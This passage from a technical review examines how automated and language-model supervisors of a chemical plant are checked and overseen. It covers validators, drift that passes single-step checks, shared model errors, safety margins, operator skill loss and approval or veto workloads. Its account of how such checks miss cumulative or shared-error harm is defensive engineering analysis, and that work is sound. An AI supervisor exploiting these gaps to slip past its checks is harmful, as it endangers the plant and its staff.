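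Written rules helped Llama most, probably through the form it had to fill in or the feedback it received after a rejection. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing when it had no check, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. A check that only rejects commands can't make a model issue one. The trial didn't separate the effects of the form and feedback from those of the rules themselves.

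In four scenarios the condenser lost most of its cooling. A separate analysis tested each permitted action on its own, including starting pumps, cutting feed, emergency cooling and changing temperatures. None kept the plant within its limits. Combinations might have worked, but the analysis didn't test them. For a supervisor limited to single actions, the right decision was to call for help, and a better check could not have saved production.

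### Harm that builds up between checks

A thirty-minute simulation can miss damage that takes longer to develop or results from several steps. Suppose a supervisor raises the column's bottoms target by 0.2 percentage points at each decision, starting from 1 per cent. The target reaches a limit of 3 per cent after ten decisions, and a check that covers only the next half-hour may accept nearly all of them. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports the same weakness on a whole plant, where all three trips under language-model supervision followed actions that the validator had approved individually.

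The Simplex rule for the tank doesn't have this problem, because it accepts only states from which the trusted controller can still prevent an overflow. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a short simulation can give the same protection if it ends in a state already known to be safe under the backup controller. Rosenthal's check didn't require this. A simpler precaution is to measure drift from the operator's original specification instead of from the last accepted target. If the supervisor may move the bottoms target by no more than 0.3 points in total, the software blocks the second step.

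Neither method detects harm to something that nobody included in the limits, such as wear on a catalyst.

### When the planner and the check share an error

A check adds little protection if it uses the same model as the supervisor. Suppose that in this model the tank's valve closes at its normal speed. If the real valve has slowed to half that speed, the supervisor's plan will overfill the tank, and the check will approve the plan because it uses the same wrong speed.

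The trials can't show how often this happens because their checks, like Alhazmi's, relied on almost perfect information about the plant. *OperAItor* simulated proposals on an exact copy of the plant, including its current faults, and Rosenthal used a copy of the simulated column.

*OperAItor* also paused the plant while the agents decided. Without supervision, the plant stops about seven minutes after a reflux pump fails. Mistral with the simulation check took nearly seven minutes per decision on average, so it would probably have been too late to start the standby pump if the plant had kept running.

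Engineers can reduce shared errors by basing part of the check on something simpler than the full model. For example, the tank can't fill faster than liquid flows into it, however the rest of the column behaves. A separate flow meter and a few lines of arithmetic would catch some mistakes that a detailed simulation would repeat. Plants keep the safety instrumented system separate from ordinary control for the same reason.

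### What strict limits cost

In *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of caution in a simulated process that makes antibodies. The plant must reject the product unless at least 35 per cent of it carries a certain sugar pattern. Because 35 per cent is also the most profitable value, the target lies on the limit, as it did on Rosenthal's column.

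| Arrangement | Violations of the limit | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | Frequent | 1.43 |
| With an action filter | Frequent but milder | 1.06 |
| With a filter and a safety margin | None | 1.28 |

The filter with a margin was better than no filter, but eliminating every violation cost about a fifth more than tolerating mild ones. Wang and colleagues therefore let the software adjust the margin based on measured losses, which cut the cost of violations by more than 60 per cent compared with no filter. This makes sense when a violation means a rejected batch, but not when it means a burst pressure vessel, because the software would have to learn the margin from actual bursts.

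Strict checks can also leave operators with much of the work that the owner wanted to automate. In a small pilot on four scenarios, Alhazmi added a cautious rule limiting when the language model could act. The share of operating time that the model managed without handing over to an operator fell from 100 to 41 per cent.

### How wide the envelope may be

For a limit that the plant can afford to cross occasionally, the right margin is a matter of cost. Suppose each hundredth of a bar that the column stays below its trip pressure costs 50 dollars a day in lost output, and a trip costs 20,000 dollars. If pressure surges larger than *m* bar occur 0.1*e*^(−*m*/0.02) times a day, the daily cost of a margin of *m* bar is

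$$C(m)=5000\,m+2000\,e^{-m/0.02}$$

The plant loses the least, 400 dollars a day, with a margin of about 0.06 bar. It loses 2,000 dollars a day with no margin and about 750 with a margin of 0.15 bar. Most of these figures can come from operating records, because surges of this size are common enough to count.

If crossing the limit cost 2 million dollars instead, the same formula would put the best margin at about 0.15 bar. But that result depends on surges that should occur about once in fifty years according to the same curve, and no plant has enough records to check this. For severe limits, engineers have to calculate the worst case from the physics, as with the tank, and test whether the backup equipment performs as the calculation assumes.

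A competent supervisor does not test the check hard enough, as Alhazmi's trial without a validator showed. Engineers should test it with deliberately bad supervisors, including one that drifts slowly and one that acts on a false sensor reading. They should run the check with a model that is wrong in realistic ways, let the plant keep running while the software decides, and continue for days rather than an hour.

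They would then repeat the test with envelopes of several widths, counting the dangerous actions that got through, the harmless ones the software blocked, and the production lost. One run should use only the fallback settings, with no supervisor. If the plant does as well in that run, as Rosenthal's column did in those three conditions, a wider envelope would add risk without any benefit.

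## Whether people can supervise an autonomous plant

When an automatic check blocks a proposal and has no safe setting to fall back on, a person has to decide what the plant does next. Task-level control, broad objectives and authority granted function by function all rely on people at some point to take over or approve an action, on the assumption that they are still able to do so.

### Bainbridge's argument

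*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the best-known reason to doubt that people can supervise an autonomous plant. Designers automate the work they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, which tends to be rare and difficult. Automation also takes away the everyday work through which operators learned to handle the difficult cases.

Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new value in a few smooth steps, while a novice overshoots and corrects. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice, yet has to take over just when something is wrong with it. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people learn it by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next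 generation would not have those skills. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, operators of new reactors may perform few manual actions in routine operation.

Operators also need to know the plant's current state. In manually controlled plants, they used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator called to a failing column doesn't have that time. In the validator trials, the simulated acetone plant stopped about seven minutes after its reflux pump failed.

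Asking operators to watch continuously doesn't solve this. Even a motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little is happening, so the plant has to rely on alarms. A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as the self-tuning temperature loop did for nearly three weeks. The owner installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, so an operator can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

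Bainbridge based this argument on studies of manual control, memory and attention, and did not compare automated plants with manual ones. She noted an exception for operators who deal with frequent alarms, because they keep getting practice. The problem should therefore be worst in the most reliable plants, which may need to spend the most on training.

### What 18 experiments found

Wickens and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after a failure. They call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is the 2014 review that Jamieson and Skraaning criticised, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree counted as higher if the machine did more of a given function or took over a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing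 the data.

The experiments measured different things, so the analysts ranked the results within each experiment and calculated their correlation with the level of automation. A value of +1 means that every increase in automation raised the measure, and −1 means that every increase lowered it.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
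| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. The reduction in workload was the least certain result, because two experiments found a strong increase.

The losses grew when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, plausibly because people who still choose the actions have to keep thinking about the process. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was about −0.9. But only two of them measured that performance, so the correlation is much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

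The method also treats a small statistically significant difference the same as a large one. It indicates that people usually did worse after losing more automation, but not whether they took ten seconds longer or wrecked the equipment, so a plant owner can't use it to estimate the cost of a failed handover.

### Licensed operators in nuclear simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four studies done in nuclear control-room simulators. The 1998 study was inconclusive because they could justify ranking its scenarios by amount of automation in almost any order. The other three did not show the expected trade-off.

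| Study | Participants | Work that the automation did | Result with more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| French simulator, 2002 | Mostly engineers, each working alone | Helped with operating procedures | More efficient routine work; no effect on handling failures, awareness or workload |
| Norwegian simulator, 2002 | Licensed crews | Helped with procedures for testing the pressure-relief system | Better awareness; no effect on workload or handling failures |
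| Norwegian simulator, 2009 | Operators new to automation that ran a whole plant | Took the plant from cold to half power | No sign of the expected loss of performance |

In the 2009 study, the researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases among 144 and had experts examine each one. But this was an exploratory study of highly automated operation, so it can't show what less automation would have done. Jamieson and Skraaning's presentation lists the French participants as licensed operators in a comparison table, but elsewhere describes them as mostly engineers. The best test of licensed operators is therefore the Norwegian experiment of 2002.

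In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) presented that experiment as evidence against the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve had failed while the automation kept working. This probably explains much of the conflict, because working automation should help a crew deal with a broken valve.

The two sides also measured awareness differently. The nuclear crews judged how important plant measurements were. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know a valve's position is important without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the measure had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. The measure may well capture something useful, but an operator taking over a column needs to know the actual values.

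Expertise could matter too. Licensed operators have years of training, while the students in most of the pooled experiments learned the task just for the study. Neither body of evidence separates the effect of expertise from that of the kind of failure. The nuclear experiment was also small, with eight crews in each condition.

The nuclear crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, since they reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, but their measured performance didn't suffer. Self-ratings can also mislead in the other direction. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study in which people using automated driving overestimated their readiness to respond and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand.

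Both results may be right for the distillation column, and its owner has to prepare for two kinds of failure. If a valve sticks while the supervisor is working, the nuclear experiment is more relevant, and the operator may be better off with the supervisor's help. If the supervisor stops, or keeps working with a false reading, the meta-analysis is more relevant, though most of its participants did much simpler work.

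### AI advisers in a simulated control room

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested operator support on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants were mainly master's students in chemical engineering, and the analysis covered 87 of them. One group had paper procedures and an unsorted list of alarms. The second also had the alarms sorted by priority, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI adviser. The adviser detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and listed steps suited to the plant's current state.

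Each participant faced two faults in the methanol tank's pressure control and one in the cooling system, which threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. In the third case, the participant had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes while a colleague repaired the equipment.

| Fault | Effect of sorting the alarms | Effect of adding the AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Fewer alarms | Quicker reaction and recovery, fewer alarms |
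| Nitrogen supply to the tank fails | No clear difference | Quicker reaction and recovery, more accurate settings, safer outcomes |
| Reactor cooling fails, with a flood of alarms | Fewer failures, but less accurate settings | More alarms acknowledged, no clear effect on failures |

The adviser helped most with the easier faults. In the hardest case, where an operator most needs help, sorting the alarms reduced failures and the adviser made no measurable difference. This contrast is only suggestive, because Amazu and colleagues made nearly a hundred comparisons and report no correction for making so many. About five could look significant by chance. The benefit of sorting alarms in the hardest case could be one of these, but the faster recoveries in the two easier cases are too clear to be due to chance.

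*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compares 47 people on the same simulator, some with the adviser and some without, and probably includes some of the same participants. Those with the adviser reacted faster and reported a lower task load, but scored lower on situation awareness. Plants recovered about as often in both groups. These comparisons come mostly from a chart of averages, without significance tests.

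Lower awareness doesn't necessarily mean worse control. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. Awareness could matter more if the adviser stopped working or gave bad advice, but neither analysis of the formaldehyde plant reports testing this. The 2024 analysis treats the adviser's recommended settings as ideal and scores people by how closely they followed them.

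Macnamara (2026) argues that people may be especially prone to over-trust AI. Older automation gives the same output for the same input, whereas AI responds to new situations and often imitates an expert. If so, experiments with rule-based automation may underestimate how often operators will accept a bad recommendation from AI.

Both analyses also tested people acting on an AI's advice. Supervising an AI that acts on its own is a different job, and how long it takes depends on what the operator has to do.

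### Approving, vetoing and taking over

Suppose the column's supervisor proposes new settings every five minutes, and the operator needs two minutes to check each proposal against the trends and the day's orders. Approving every action then takes

$$12\ \text{decisions per hour}\times 2\ \text{minutes}=24\ \text{minutes per hour}$$

One operator could handle two such columns with 12 minutes an hour to spare, but three would need 72 minutes of review an hour. Even two could cause delays if the supervisors responded to alarms instead of a fixed clock. With proposals arriving at random, the average wait before a review begins is

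$$W=\frac{\rho\,t}{2(1-\rho)}=\frac{0.8\times 2}{2\times 0.2}=4\ \text{minutes}$$

where *ρ* is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up and *t* is the length of a review. Approval would come six minutes after the proposal on average, by which time the plant may have changed.

Task-level control leaves operators much less to review. A grade-change procedure that needs two approvals in an eight-hour shift takes four minutes of the operator's time, while the supervisor's 96 proposals take more than three hours. During the six months of manual review at Yokkaichi, checking one proposal every fifteen minutes would have taken about eight minutes an hour.

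Rare errors make careful review harder. If an operator reviews about 100 proposals in a shift and 1 per cent are bad, there will be about one bad proposal to catch. An operator who mistakenly rejects 3 per cent of the good proposals will turn down about three, and may reasonably conclude that checking does more harm than good. Checking can also duplicate the work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

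With a veto, the supervisor acts unless the operator stops it in time. The supervisor no longer waits for approval, but the operator still has to review its proposals. If the operator has two minutes to object and needs two minutes to check, each review has to start at once. An operator who checks one proposal in four spends only six minutes an hour on reviews but cannot stop bad decisions among the other three. Inattention is also more dangerous than it is with approval. If the operator falls asleep, the supervisor keeps changing the settings, whereas it would leave them alone if it needed approval. A veto suits small, reversible changes in reflux better than opening a vent.

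Handling exceptions takes the least time overall. Suppose the supervisor calls for help twice a week, and each call takes 20 minutes to understand and 10 to resolve. That averages about 21 seconds an hour, so a manager might assign twenty columns to one operator. But each call occupies the operator for half an hour, and a power cut could trigger calls from several columns at once.

| Role | Time for one column | When the operator must act | Main danger |
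|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 24 minutes an hour | Before the plant has changed much | Delay, or approval without checking |
| Monitor with a veto | 24 minutes an hour to check everything | Before the supervisor acts | Inattention lets a bad action through |
| Handle exceptions | One hour a week | Before the plant reaches a limit | Out-of-date knowledge and lost skill |

The designer can shorten approval by letting the operator approve a range instead of each value. For example, the operator might spend five minutes each hour deciding how far the reflux may move over the next hour. The operator is then in effect setting a small operating envelope, and software has to keep the supervisor inside it.

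### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A popular remedy is to show operators what the automation is doing and why. A lecture published by NASA describes this transparency as a way to reduce problems when highly automated systems fail. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped when the automation controlled individual plant components. In a third experiment, it did not produce the same benefits when the automation carried out procedures. A supervisory system pursuing a broad objective is more like procedure automation than component automation.

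*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviewed tests of a leading framework for these displays. The US military developed the framework for its decision aids. The displays sometimes improved performance but usually had no clear effect on workload, and the results for trust were inconsistent. Of two experiments that reported on awareness, one found small improvements and the other found none. Designers had implemented the framework in different ways, so the mixed results may be due as much to individual displays as to the principle. For the column, it would be sensible to show the supervisor's next intended setting and the limit it is monitoring, but not to rely on the display to keep operators ready.

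To keep operators from losing their skills, Bainbridge recommends that they control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Operators can learn how the process behaves on a simple simulator, but they need a realistic one to develop fast, accurate reactions. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so she would also train operators in general strategies for working out what is wrong. She bases these recommendations on research into skill and fault-finding, not on a trial in a highly automated plant. The 2014 meta-analysis doesn't show how well such practice works either, because none of its experiments gave participants training in automation failures beforehand.

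Operators may welcome practice in manual control. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch it to manual.

Handover is easier to plan if the system calls the operator before the emergency. Suppose the operator of the holding tank that overflows at 5 metres needs 20 minutes to understand the situation. If the level is rising at 0.05 metres per minute, the system has to call by 4 metres. At 0.2 metres per minute, it has to call at 1 metre, when the tank is nearly empty and nothing looks wrong. A person can handle the first case, but the second needs an automatic response. Bainbridge also concludes that failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response, and adds that nobody should build the process if failure would be unacceptable and no reliable automatic response exists.

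The evidence on changing the division of work during operation is more encouraging. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* pooled studies from 2000 to 2025 in which people and automation exchanged functions as conditions changed. These arrangements reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust developed better when events or the operator's own condition triggered the change. This supports handing over work for a clear reason, such as a failed analyser, but it doesn't establish how much warning to give.

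Sorting alarms by priority is cheap, and it may have helped in the hardest case on the formaldehyde plant. An owner could reasonably do that first and then use drills to find out how long operators need to take over.

### An experiment on broad objectives

None of these studies shows whether a broad objective itself makes supervision harder. An automated supervisor with a broad objective usually makes more decisions than a system following a written procedure, and its decisions are harder to predict. Either difference could burden the operator. If the problem is the number of decisions, the designer can slow the automated supervisor down, but that may not help much if the problem is that operators can't tell what it will do next.

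Researchers could record an autonomous supervisor as it runs a simulated column for least energy, then compare three groups of crews. The first group would oversee the supervisor live. The second would see the same settings at the same times, but as a written procedure they had read beforehand. The third would use the plant's ordinary procedure, which has fewer steps. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of not knowing the plan, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of extra decisions.

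Each crew would work for several hours before anything went wrong, because a short session wouldn't test attention. Each would then face only one of three failures, since a crew can be surprised only once. Some crews would face a stuck valve while the automation kept working, others would have the automation stop, and the rest would have it continue with a false temperature reading. Including all three failures would address the main dispute over the nuclear experiment.

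The researchers would measure how long crews took to notice the failure, how often they prevented a trip and how many good actions they stopped. They would also pause the simulation and ask the crews about specifics, such as the reflux rate or whether a valve was open. They should repeat the comparison for the approval, veto and exception roles, since an objective that is easy to supervise in one role may be hard in another.

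By the rule of thumb used earlier for design teams, detecting a large difference of 0.8 standard deviations takes about 25 crews in each group. Comparing three groups would therefore take 75 crews for one kind of failure and 225 for all three, and repeating the tests for the other roles would take more. Large samples are possible outside the control room. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) recruited 234 manufacturing managers online for a study of AI decision support, but experienced operators are much scarcer. The NRC has dealt with this by developing control-room experiments for novices and then checking the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. Researchers could likewise use novices to find which failure and role cause the most trouble, and save the experienced crews for those.

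If the live group missed more failures than the group that had read the same plan in advance, broad objectives would have a drawback that faster reviewing couldn't remove. If the two groups did equally well but both did worse than the crews with the ordinary procedure, the owner could keep the objective and have the supervisor change the settings less often.
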